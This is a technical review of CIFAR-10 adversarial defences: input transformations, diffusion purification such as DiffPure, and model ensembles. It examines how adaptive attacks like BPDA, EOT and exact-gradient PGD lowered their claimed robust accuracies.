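The other 2.4 points of the AutoAttack gain remain when A3 is off. They are more credible because the network is then an ordinary ResNet-18. Its accuracy is 4.84 points higher under PGD-20 than under AutoAttack, the same gap as for the network trained without A3. This part of the gain comes from how A3 changes training, and it is slightly smaller than the 2.7 points that the same ResNet-18 gains from TRADES.

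## Does transforming or purifying the image before classification help?

On CIFAR-10, transforming the image before classification has added little robustness that survives a well-designed attack. Thermometer encoding, PixelDefend and ME-Net have robust accuracies between 0% and 32% after re-evaluation. DiffPure, which cleans up images with a diffusion model, was claimed to have 70.64% accuracy at 8/255. Later attacks lowered this to about 47%, or to 17% if the attacker gets repeated tries. Adversarial training does better than all of these defences, and adding a transformation to it has often made it worse.

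### Compressing, cropping and quilting

An adversarial change is small and precisely tuned to the network, so an operation that discards fine detail might ruin it and still leave the object recognisable. In 2018 Guo and colleagues tried five such operations, on ImageNet photographs and not on CIFAR-10:

- Bit-depth reduction keeps fewer levels for each pixel value.
- JPEG compression turns blocks of pixels into frequency components and rounds them.
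- Cropping and rescaling enlarges a part of the image.
- Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills the gaps as smoothly as possible.
- Image quilting replaces small patches with similar patches from clean photographs.

The best of these kept over 60% accuracy at a normalised ℓ2 distance of 0.01. Guo and colleagues found no successful white-box attack and credited the randomness, which an attacker cannot predict, but an attacker only needs to know how the defence draws its random numbers. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the strongest of the five to 0% at the same distance, on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used BPDA with the identity function against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, EOT against cropping and rescaling, and both against total variance minimisation and quilting.

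The identity function approximates such operations well because they barely alter an ordinary image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the inputs and outputs of several filters and finds that averaging, Gaussian blurring and JPEG compression largely preserve the image's structure.

Having many possible transformations does not help much either. Another 2018 defence for ImageNet enlarges each 299×299 image to a random size below 331×331 and pads it to 331×331 at a random position, which gives 12,528 combinations. Its developers called attacking a large share of these "computationally impossible" and tested only attacks on a few fixed combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy. EOT samples new combinations at each step, so it does not need to cover them all. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, counting an attack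 as successful only if the altered image fooled the defence ten times out of ten.

The published figures for the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) also come from ImageNet and from an ineffective BPDA attack, so they are weak evidence of its robustness on CIFAR-10.

### Thermometer encoding, PixelDefend and ME-Net

Three transformation defences with published CIFAR-10 results lost much of their claimed accuracy in later tests. All figures are percentages under an ℓ∞ limit.

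| Defence | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Attack | Limit | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50 | 0 | BPDA | 0.031 | 10,000 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80 | 30 | BPDA | 0.031 | 10,000 |
| PixelDefend | 46 | 9 | BPDA | 0.031 | 10,000 |
| ME-Net | 40.8 | 18.2 | AutoAttack with EOT | 8/255 | 1,000 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 52.8 | 26.3 | AutoAttack with EOT | 8/255 | 1,000 |

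**Thermometer encoding** replaces each pixel value with a row of digits, one for each threshold, and sets a digit to 1 if the value exceeds its threshold. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero. The developers attacked the codes with their own method, LS-PGA, which they also used for adversarial training.

In their BPDA attack, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit's sudden jump with a ramp that starts at the threshold:

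min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 ),

where x is the pixel value, l the number of levels and k the position of the digit. For x = 0.66 the ramp has a slope of 1 for the six digits that are on and 0 for the other four. The attack therefore adds up the classifier's gradients for those six digits and moves the pixel accordingly. Without adversarial training, this left 1% accuracy at a limit of only 0.015.

The original evaluation already gave reason to doubt the defence's robustness. Adversarial images from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the accuracy of the defence's adversarially trained version to 67%, compared with 80% under the white-box attack.

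**PixelDefend** uses a generative model to estimate how probable an image is, then greedily adjusts the image within the perturbation limit to make it as probable as possible before classification. The claimed 46% is for an ordinary ResNet; the 75% that Uesato and colleagues list comes from a different evaluation. PixelDefend's developers dismissed an attack on the whole defence because differentiating through the adjustments would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish, but BPDA avoids both problems.

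**ME-Net** deletes a large random share of the pixels and reconstructs the image by matrix estimation, which assumes that the image has a simple overall structure. The classifier trains on these reconstructions. ME-Net's evaluation used BPDA with several random restarts but didn't average gradients over different deletions. Restarts change the attack's starting point, but each step still follows a gradient from a single random deletion.

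Tramèr and colleagues first repeated the BPDA attack with 200 PGD steps at 8/255, which left 35% accuracy for a network with standard training and 50% for an adversarially trained one. Averaging 40 gradients per step reduced these accuracies to 15% and 32%. This combination of BPDA and EOT was stronger than AutoAttack's randomised version against the network with standard training but weaker against the adversarially trained one, although the two evaluations may have used different trained networks.

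They also attacked ME-Net's classifier on its own, without deleting pixels or reconstructing the image, and could not get its accuracy below 10%. An undefended network would have dropped to about zero. Much of ME-Net's remaining robustness therefore seems to come from training on damaged images, with little from the preprocessing at test time.

None of these defences improved on adversarial training when combined with it. In one study, an adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding kept 30% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031, while Mądry's adversarially trained network kept 47%. PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained classifier. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 32% with ME-Net and over 40% without it. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net probably did worse because the attack used during training was too weak, as with k-WTA.

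### Trans-defense: an attack that leaves out the denoiser

Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, trained a network to remove adversarial changes. It splits the image into coarse and fine detail with a wavelet transform, because attacks alter the fine detail most, and it combines the two with transformer layers. They then retrained the classifier on denoised images. At a limit of 0.05, or about 13 levels, they report these accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

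| Defence | FGSM, one step | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 61.71 | 64.81 |
| Trans-defense without retraining | 71.71 | 74.81 |
| Trans-defense | 84.06 | 83.29 |

The 83.29% result is suspiciously high. Robust accuracy can only fall as the limit grows, so if the result were correct, Trans-defense would also keep at least 83.29% at the smaller limit of 8/255, almost ten points above the leading RobustBench entry. The PGD attack was also weak, since it did worse than a single-step attack against two of the three defences in the table and only slightly better against the third.

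Pramanick and colleagues describe a denoiser that receives images from an already attacked data set. They report no attack that computes gradients through the denoiser and the classifier together. Their results show that the denoiser removes changes made without regard to it, which is useful against an attacker who doesn't know it exists. These results cannot establish white-box robust accuracy, because a white-box attacker would look for changes that the denoiser leaves in place or makes worse.

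Such an attack would be simple here. The denoiser is deterministic and consists of ordinary differentiable layers, so PGD could attack the denoiser and classifier as a single network, without BPDA or EOT.

### How DiffPure purifies an image

DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) purifies images with a diffusion model that was not trained on adversarial images, and it works with an existing classifier. Purification has three stages.

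**Add noise.** The defence mixes the image x with Gaussian noise ε:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε.

The time t* sets how much noise diffusion purification adds. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a noise schedule in which 100 of 1,000 noising steps give an α of about 0.90. At that α, the image keeps 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels, compared with the attacker's limit of 8.

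**Run the reverse process.** The model removes the noise in many small steps. In the notation used here, a step of length h changes the noisy image x̂ to

x̂ + ½βh · ( x̂ + 2s(x̂, t) ) + √(βh) · z.

Here β is the noise rate and z is fresh random noise. A neural network computes the score s, which estimates the direction in which x̂ would become more probable among natural images with the same amount of noise. The x̂ term in the brackets restores the contrast, and the score term moves the image towards natural images.

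**Classify.** The classifier labels the result.

The noise is meant to hide the attacker's change so that the reverse process rebuilds a natural photograph of the same object. Too little noise leaves the change in place, and too much destroys the object as well. When Lee and Kim increased the number of noising steps from 30 to 300, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy peaked at about 200.

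### Why the gradient is hard to compute

Every reverse step is a full pass through a large network. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of all these passes, and a graphics card with 40 GB of memory could hold only 20 steps in Lee and Kim's experiments. The noise is a separate obstacle, because it makes EOT necessary and so multiplies the computation. Evaluators have dealt with the memory problem in four ways:

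- **BPDA** treats the purifier as the identity function on the backward pass.
- **The adjoint method** reconstructs the path by solving a second equation backwards in time. It needs little memory, but errors of the numerical solver distort the gradient.
- **A surrogate process** removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, which fit in memory.
- **Checkpointing** stores only the image at each step and recomputes the rest when needed. It gives the exact gradient if the implementation is correct, at the cost of extra computation.

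BPDA works much less well on diffusion purifiers than on JPEG compression because the identity function approximates the purifiers poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that they make substantial, structured changes even to unaltered images.

A purifier can also appear robust because gradients through it are hard to compute. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers with a short diffusion process were vulnerable and that a moderate length gave higher robust accuracy. It attributes this partly to gradients being easier to compute through a short process. Lengthening the process may therefore raise measured robust accuracy by making the attack weaker.

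### From 70.64% to 46.84%

DiffPure's own evaluation used AutoAttack with gradients from the adjoint method, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the result as 70.64% at 8/255. Lee and Kim compared gradient methods on a WRN-28-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, using 512 random test images as DiffPure had. They ran PGD with EOT for 200 steps, averaging 20 gradients at each. Accuracy was 81.45% with BPDA and 74.38% with the adjoint method, but only 46.84% with the surrogate process. The defence, limit and images were the same, so the 27.5-point drop between the adjoint and surrogate results comes from the gradient method.

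Robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with the surrogate gradient. An AutoAttack result is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a diffusion purifier than for a deterministic network.

Other purifiers lost even more robust accuracy. GDMP, from 2022, adds "guidance" that pulls the output back towards the input image to preserve its content. Its robust accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA but only 24.06% under the surrogate gradient. The latter figure rose to 38.44% without guidance and fell to 6.88% when the guidance used a different measure of similarity. Clean accuracy moved in the opposite direction, from 87.70% without guidance to 89.96% with the original guidance and 93.75% with the different similarity measure. Guidance presumably preserves the attacker's change along with the rest of the image. DISCO, which restores the image with a different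 type of network, dropped from 47.18% under BPDA to zero.

*ADBM* (2024) later confirmed the result for DiffPure with exact gradients. It ran PGD with checkpointing, many steps and many random draws, and measured 45.83% robust accuracy for DiffPure with 100 reverse steps. With DDIM, a sampler that can take larger steps, robust accuracy was 41.41% with one step and 41.21% with 100, so the extra steps added a lot of computation but no measurable robustness.

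### One draw, ten draws or a majority vote

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found further errors in published checkpointing code. Rounding made some programs evaluate the network at slightly different times on the forward and backward passes. Others left out the gradient through the guidance or averaged too few random draws. After correcting these errors, they attacked DiffPure on 256 test images at 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 48.05%, scoring each altered image on a single random draw.

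They present this as a large drop from the 62.11% that Liu and colleagues reported, but it is no lower than Lee and Kim's 46.84%. However, the corrected attack took only ten steps, and with 256 images the margin of error is about six points. Based on these tests, about 47% is a fair estimate of DiffPure's robust accuracy when an attacker gets one try.

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that scoring one random draw understates the risk from repeated submissions, as Lucas and colleagues had argued for randomised defences in general. A majority vote reduces this risk. If a purifier leads to the wrong label on 20% of random draws for an altered image, the chance that ten separate submissions all get the right label is only 11%. A majority vote over ten draws gives the right label about 97% of the time, even if ties count as errors.

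Kassis and colleagues therefore scored DiffPure in both of these ways, with a WRN-70-16, 256 test images, up to 100 attack steps and ten draws both for averaging gradients and for scoring. The attack was AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Gradient | No failure in ten draws | Majority vote of ten |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.06 | 91.02 |
| BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| Exact, with corrected code | 17.19 | 39.45 |

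The 17.19% comes from a harsh test. The evaluators check ten draws after every attack step and stop at the first error, so an image can have up to 1,000 chances to fail. An image that fails on one draw in 200 would almost always count as a failure. This measure suits a spam filter that lets attackers try as often as they like. Majority voting is more informative for comparing attacks because an attack has to make most draws fail. Under majority voting, the special attack from *DiffHammer* gained almost nothing over the ordinary one once both used the corrected gradients. DiffPure kept 38.28% robust accuracy instead of 39.45%, a difference of three images.

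Kassis and colleagues also explain why purification can fail in principle. Purification is justified on the assumption that the reverse process always moves towards natural images, but each step depends on a neural network's score, which the attacker can influence through the input. An attack that backpropagates through the whole process can therefore steer the purifier towards an image that the classifier mislabels. Only experiments can show how effective such an attack is within a perturbation limit of 8/255.

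MimicDiffusion purifies an image by generating a new one from pure noise, using the input only as guidance. Its claimed accuracies are 92.67% on a WRN-28-10 and 92.26% on a WRN-70-16. The input affects the loss only through the guidance, which is itself a gradient, so an attack needs second derivatives. Standard software omits these by default, and Kassis and colleagues found that this left the original evaluation without meaningful gradients. With the second derivatives included and 128 draws, majority-vote accuracy was 25.78% and 27.73% respectively, lower than DiffPure's even though MimicDiffusion had claimed much higher accuracy.

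### Smooth changes that survive the noise

Majority voting gives purification some real protection at 8/255, but not against smoother changes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 41 levels at each pixel, it hides an eight-level change to a single pixel. Averaged over an 8×8 block, however, the noise has a standard deviation of only about five levels, so an eight-level shift across the whole block is still detectable.

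The low-frequency attack that Kassis and colleagues designed relies on such changes. It passes the altered image through a chain of adjustable filters, which spread each change over neighbouring pixels. It keeps LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference, below 0.05 instead of using the 8/255 limit. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy with a majority vote of 128 draws fell to 2.73% with a WRN-28-10 and 3.13% with a WRN-70-16. With an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 behind DiffPure, accuracy was only 0.78%. These figures belong to a different threat model and do not replace the 39.45%, but they show that purification does not protect against every kind of small change.

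### Purification with an adversarially trained classifier

DiffPure's developers reported that purification and adversarial training work better together, a result that relied on the adjoint method. Lee and Kim found the opposite with PGD and EOT at 8/255, using five denoising steps in both the attack and the defence:

| Classifier | No purification | 100 noising steps | 200 noising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
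| TRADES | 55.32 | 54.02 | 51.52 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 69.03 | 58.24 | 52.97 |

The stronger classifier loses 16 points with the larger amount of noise. A plausible reason is that it already withstands most of the attacker's changes, while the purifier's distortions make the images harder to recognise.

### Replies from purification's defenders

After casting doubt on existing purifiers, Lee and Kim proposed a stronger one. It purifies the image eight times with gradually increasing noise and combines ten such runs. This raised robust accuracy on a WRN-28-10 from 46.84% to 55.82% under PGD with the most damaging surrogate they tried. In the same comparison, an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 reached 66.01% under PGD. The purifier also needs 4,700 denoising passes per classification, while the adversarially trained network needs one pass.

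Evaluations of later purifiers often use the same surrogate gradient. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses it in every experiment, citing Lee and Kim's finding that it produces the stronger attack. But Lee and Kim were comparing it with the adjoint method, and they recommended exact backpropagation wherever memory allows. Checkpointing now makes exact backpropagation possible for long reverse processes, so a new robustness claim based only on the surrogate is incompletely tested.

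Another reply is to accept that current purifiers do not really purify. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests the models against an attacker who knows the random draws in advance, and concludes that they evade attacks through randomness and cannot remove adversarial changes. The 2026 study of filters also finds that purification rarely restores the network's original response and more often suppresses or redirects the effect of a change.

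The proposed remedy, Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), trains the diffusion model on adversarial changes that have been reshaped to resemble Gaussian noise. This gives up one of purification's main advantages, which is that the model doesn't need to be trained on attacks. ADDT could make the purifier actually remove adversarial changes, and experiments with several diffusion methods and data sets support it. As with k-WTA and ME-Net, the benefit depends on how strong the training attack is.

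*TARO* (2026) responds to the low-frequency attack with a purifier that corrects the image by optimisation with a diffusion model. In its tests on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10 and 20 draws, one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure with the newer EDM model both dropped to 0.0% robust accuracy, while TARO remained substantially more robust. TARO also withstood images made to attack the DiffPure version. That transfer test is a useful check for masked gradients, but it doesn't show how TARO performs against an attack adapted to it. To test that, independent evaluators would need to differentiate through TARO's optimisation, as they eventually did through DiffPure's reverse process.

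Diffusion classifiers use a diffusion model to classify the image directly. They add noise to the image, have the model predict that noise given each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest average prediction error. The idea is that the model should denoise a photograph of a cat best when given the label "cat". This removes one weakness of DiffPure, which passes the purified image to a separate, vulnerable classifier that can mislabel it. The method still requires many network passes with random noise for each of the ten classes, so evaluating it involves the same problems of memory and averaging. Any claimed accuracy needs to come from an evaluation that uses exact gradients and enough random draws, and that states clearly how many draws decide the label.

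## Does averaging several models or several random passes help?

Averaging the outputs of several undefended networks adds almost no robustness on CIFAR-10 once an attack targets the average. When re-evaluated, three published ensembles had less than 5% accuracy at the perturbation limits tested. A fourth, "Ensemble everything everywhere", dropped from 61.8% to 10.9%. Mixtures of one accurate and one robust network are much more robust than these ensembles, but slightly less robust than the robust network alone.

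### How an attack on the average works

An ensemble would be hard to fool if its members failed on different images, because the others could outvote the one that failed. The table shows made-up cat and dog logits from three models for a photograph of a cat. The ensemble averages the logits for each class and predicts the class with the higher average.

| Image | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Prediction |
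|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4, 2 | 3, 2 | 4, 1 | 3.67, 1.67 | cat |
| Attack on A alone | 2, 4 | 2.8, 2.2 | 3.8, 1.2 | 2.87, 2.47 | cat |
| Attack on the average | 2.6, 3.2 | 2.3, 2.9 | 3.1, 2.2 | 2.67, 2.77 | dog |
| Extreme attack on A | 1, 9 | 2.8, 2.2 | 3.8, 1.2 | 2.53, 4.13 | dog |

The attack on A alone fails because it barely changes the outputs of B and C. An attacker who knows the ensemble will instead shift the outputs of all three models a little, which changes the averaged prediction even though C still predicts "cat". The last row shows another weakness of averaging logits: one very confident member can decide the result.

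PGD can attack an ensemble as if it were a single network, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Let g_m be the gradient of model m's margin, the correct logit minus the wrong one. To a first approximation, changing every pixel value by at most ε can lower the average margin of M models by

ε · ‖(g₁ + … + g_M)/M‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. If adversarial images transfer between the members because their gradients point the same way, the ensemble loses as much margin as a single model.

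Averaging models helps less than one might expect, even when their gradients are unrelated. Suppose all gradient entries have the same size and three models agree on their signs only by chance. All three then agree on a quarter of the entries. On the rest, one sign cancels another, leaving a third of the effect. The attack therefore keeps 1/4 + 3/4 · 1/3 = 1/2 of its strength. With ten models, it keeps about a quarter.

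*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) tested a plain average of ten ResNet-18 networks with AutoAttack's two APGD attacks. The average was more robust than a single network at every perturbation limit, but its accuracy at 8/255 was still about 0%.

Very different networks can also fail together. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) mixed an ordinary ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one and attacked the mixture with PGD-20. Images made against the robust network alone had little effect on the ordinary one, so the two have different weaknesses. But once the ordinary network had more than about 0.33% of the weight in the attacked mixture, it was less accurate than the robust network on the resulting images.

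### Three ensembles that failed

**Diversity training**, which Pang and colleagues published in 2019, adds two terms to the training loss. One rewards uncertainty in the ensemble's combined prediction. The other rewards members for spreading their remaining probability over different wrong classes, so that they can disagree without giving up the correct one. The claimed accuracy was 48.4% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues started from the original attack code and changed it step by step:

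| Attack | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Original: 10 steps of a tenth of the limit | 48.4 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three runs per image | 7 |
| Boundary attack added | 5 |
| Boundary attack repeated | 0 |

Unlike PGD, which starts at or near the original image, the boundary attack by Brendel and Bethge starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

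Most of the robustness claimed for diversity training disappeared when the attack took more and larger steps. The original attack had stopped too early, and nothing in the training method obviously masks gradients. The original paper used several attacks, but PGD and two close variants all took the same ten steps, so their agreement added little evidence.

Verma and Swami's 2019 defence, **error-correcting codes**, gives each class a string of zeros and ones and trains one network per digit. The ensemble chooses the class whose string is closest to the networks' outputs. If "cat" is 00111 and "dog" is 11100, an output of 10111 is one digit from "cat" and three from "dog", so the ensemble still chooses "cat" despite one wrong network.

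The original paper claimed 57% accuracy at a limit of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image plain grey, so the paper's attack must have been failing. Tramèr and colleagues traced this to a chain of sigmoid, logarithm and softmax functions that made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the sigmoids and the logarithm and switched to the CW loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts per class, brought it below 5%.

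**EMPIR**, from 2020, takes a majority vote of three networks that store numbers with different precision. One is an ordinary network. The other two use two-bit activations, one with four-bit weights and the other with two-bit weights. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities. The average is a rough approximation of the vote, since an attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

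The EMPIR paper reported 13.5% accuracy at the much larger limit of 0.1. Raising the limit cannot raise accuracy, so the 1.5% at the smaller limit contradicts that claim too.

### Averaging random passes

One network can also act as an ensemble if it adds random noise and averages many passes. Averaging makes the prediction vary less, which only helps if most passes are right. If an altered image gets the correct label on 60% of passes, a majority vote over 51 independent passes is correct about 93% of the time. If the attack lowers the share to 40%, the vote is correct only about 7% of the time, compared with 40% for a single pass.

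*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) tested a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 that adds noise before its layers. Under a weak C&W attack, averaging 50 passes was about eight percentage points more accurate than using one. When the average distortion exceeded 0.93, averaging was less accurate than using one pass. The paper attributes this reversal to most passes being wrong under a strong attack, while a single pass may still be right by luck.

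Randomised networks are more robust if they are also adversarially trained. One 2019 defence averages several residual networks with noise added inside their blocks and trains them on adversarial images. Its claimed accuracy was 51.48% at 8/255. Croce and Hein's randomised version of AutoAttack lowered this to 45.56% on the full test set, the smallest drop among their nine evaluations of randomised models. This is close to the 44.04% of Mądry's single network, so most of the robustness probably comes from adversarial training.

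Ensembles of deterministic robust networks show modest gains at best. In the 2 April 2026 copy of RobustBench, an ensemble of three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks has 51.56% robust accuracy, compared with 49.25% for a single ResNet-50 from another group. The networks were also trained differently, so averaging may account for only part of the 2.3-point difference.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

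Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined several forms of averaging and claimed robustness close to the top of the leaderboard without adversarial training. Their ResNet-152 receives four copies of each image, reduced to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and enlarged again, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Small classifiers also predict labels from the network's intermediate layers. They found in their tests that images that fooled the last layer hardly affected the earlier ones, so they treated the layers as ensemble members.

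They replaced the plain average with a rule called CrossMax, to stop one confident member from deciding the result:

1. Subtract each member's highest logit from all its logits, so that its favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member gave it.
3. For each class, take the median over the members, or the third-highest score when the members are layers of one network.

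In the last row of the earlier table, the first step turns the cat and dog logits into −8 and 0 for A, 0 and −0.6 for B, and 0 and −2.6 for C. Each class's highest score is already 0, so the second step changes nothing. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −0.6 for "dog", so CrossMax correctly predicts "cat". In the row above, where the attack has fooled two of the three members, CrossMax also predicts "dog".

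The claimed accuracies come from AutoAttack's randomised version at 8/255, on 128 test images:

| Version | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 89.17 | 41.44 |
| Intermediate layers combined | 87.14 | 53.12 |
| Last three training epochs combined | 91.06 | 67.97 |
| Three complete self-ensembles combined | 90.20 | 71.88 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 87.00 | 78.13 |

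With 128 images, the margin of error is about eight points. The third row should also have raised doubts, because it shows an apparent gain of 26.5 points from combining three nearly identical versions of one network, saved at the end of the same training run. More likely, CrossMax made the attack's search harder.

Zhang and colleagues used the public code to train the version with combined layers, then attacked it on 100 test images. When they searched for adversarial images using a plain average instead of CrossMax, as described earlier, accuracy was 32.6%. Averaging gradients over random draws lowered this to 27.5%. With up to 400 steps, up to 100 draws per step and the CW loss instead of cross-entropy, it fell to 11.3%.

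A separate APGD attack started with three times the permitted perturbation limit, then shrank it to 8/255, leaving 13.8% robust accuracy. Taking the more effective attack for each image lowered this to 10.9%, which is still a little robustness but far less than plain adversarial training achieves.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) responds to the faulty first version of this evaluation, not to the corrected results. With the 8/255 limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers, but he gives no CIFAR-10 figure. Zhang and colleagues did not attack the versions with claimed accuracies of 71.88% and 78.13%, but both use CrossMax, so neither figure is credible until someone repeats the attack without CrossMax.

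Fort also argues that some successful attacks at 8/255 change what a picture shows. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the network's wrong answers, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. This is weak evidence, because there were only two images and the choice of answers was restricted. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people score about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that such cases could explain a drop of about ten points, but not fifty.

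### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS have a different aim, which is to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, use the same basic rule as the earlier adaptive smoothing paper. The mixture gives class i the probability

(1 − α) · a_i(x) + α · r_i(x),

where a_i comes from an accurate but undefended network, r_i from a robust one, and α is between 1/2 and 1.

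In the worst case, an attacker makes the accurate network completely certain of a wrong class. This shifts the comparison by 1 − α in that class's favour. The mixture still gives the right answer if the robust network's lead for the correct class, multiplied by α, is larger, so the lead must exceed

(1 − α)/α.

At α = 0.8 the required lead is 0.25. At α = 0.5 it is 1, so even complete certainty from the robust network would only produce a tie. The table shows made-up cat and dog probabilities at α = 0.8 for three photographs of cats:

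| Image | Accurate network | Robust network | Mixture | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.52, 0.36 | cat |
| Attacked, robust lead 0.30 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.48, 0.44 | cat |
| Attacked, robust lead 0.10 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.52 | dog |

On the unaltered image, the robust network is wrong by a small margin and the accurate network corrects it, which is how mixing raises clean accuracy. On the last image, the robust network alone is right by a small margin, and mixing makes the prediction wrong. Mixing could raise robust accuracy only if the accurate network were often right on attacked images that the robust one misclassifies, and an attack on the mixture prevents that.

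The trade-off is favourable because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on a clean image. MixedNUTS strengthens this tendency by transforming the robust network's logits with three adjustable constants, so that large margins grow and small ones shrink. It also treats the accurate network's prediction as completely certain, and it needs no further training.

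For CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues chose the constants to preserve 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers on attacked images. Their robust network is Peng's, with 71.07% robust accuracy, so the target was about 70.0%. RobustBench lists these results at 8/255 on the full test set:

| Classifier | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, alone | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
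| MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 70.08 | 69.71 |
| Wang and colleagues, alone | 93.25 | 70.69 | 70.69 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23 | 68.06 | 68.06 |

MixedNUTS gains 1.92 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.36 points of robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy of 69.71% was measured with its developers' adaptive version of AutoAttack. That is only 0.37 points below the standard AutoAttack result, which gives some confidence that the mixture does not mask its gradients.

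Adaptive smoothing uses another network to set α, the weight on the robust network, for each image, and raises it if the image looks attacked. An attacker can try to fool this network too, so Bai and colleagues added a term to AutoAttack that pushes α down. Adaptive smoothing's robust accuracy is 2.6 to 3.0 points below that of the two robust networks in the table, which have a similar size and number of generated training images.

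Either mixture makes sense for someone who already has both networks and cares most about accuracy on unaltered images. However, a single network can also reach 95% clean accuracy. The vision transformer ViT-L/2 reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy in its developers' tests.

### High claims for randomised networks

Stochastic-LWTA has a claimed robust accuracy of 82.6%, almost nine points above the leading WRN-94-16. Its local winner-takes-all (LWTA) network divides the units of each layer into small groups and draws one winner per group at random, while the other units output zero.

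This design combines random draws with the kind of abrupt switching that hid k-WTA's weaknesses from gradient attacks. A convincing test would need many EOT samples, a smooth approximation of the choice of winner, and adversarial images transferred from other networks. RobustBench does not rank randomised networks, so it provides no independent check of the claimed 82.6% accuracy.

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, claim 76.63% robust accuracy for oscillatory predictive learning, which uses no adversarial images in training. They measured this with AutoAttack's randomised version at 8/255, using 20 gradient samples per step. Clean accuracy is 86.81%. The network's features are vectors that start in random directions and repeatedly rotate under the influence of the image and neighbouring vectors. Before learning the class labels, the network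 learns to predict one altered view of an image from another.

A much simpler attack in the same paper puts robust accuracy at no more than 70.59%, which is lower than claimed. Habibi and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD to make adversarial images for a ResNet-50, and their own network classified only that share correctly. Taking the worst result for each image over both attacks could lower the figure further.

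Athalye and colleagues also list a black-box attack beating a white-box one as a warning sign of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the figure, but point out that Square Attack was weaker than AutoAttack, at 81.81%, as expected when gradients are informative. However, the failed transfer test is stronger evidence than the passed Square Attack test, because it exposes adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.

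Their results for the same architecture without predictive pretraining point in the same direction:

| Network | Randomised AutoAttack | Transfer from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Without predictive pretraining | 64.98 | 67.05 |
| With predictive pretraining | 76.63 | 70.59 |

Pretraining adds 11.65 points under AutoAttack but only 3.54 under the transfer attack, so much of the AutoAttack gain may come from gradients that are harder to follow. Giving each arrow four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but lowered robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conclude that robustness needs a narrow range of settings, but the attack may work properly only outside that range.

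The paper reports a 5.34-point improvement over DiffPure's 71.29%, the best earlier figure it lists for a randomised defence under this attack. That comparison is out of date because, as described earlier, attacks with better gradients lowered DiffPure to about 47% when one random draw decides the label, and to 39.45% with a majority vote of ten. Lee and Kim's purifier, second-best in the comparison at 70.47%, fell to 55.82% on a WRN-28-10 under their own stronger PGD attack. Randomised AutoAttack overstated the robustness of both earlier defences by about 15 points or more, which is a good reason to distrust the 76.63% it gives for the new network.

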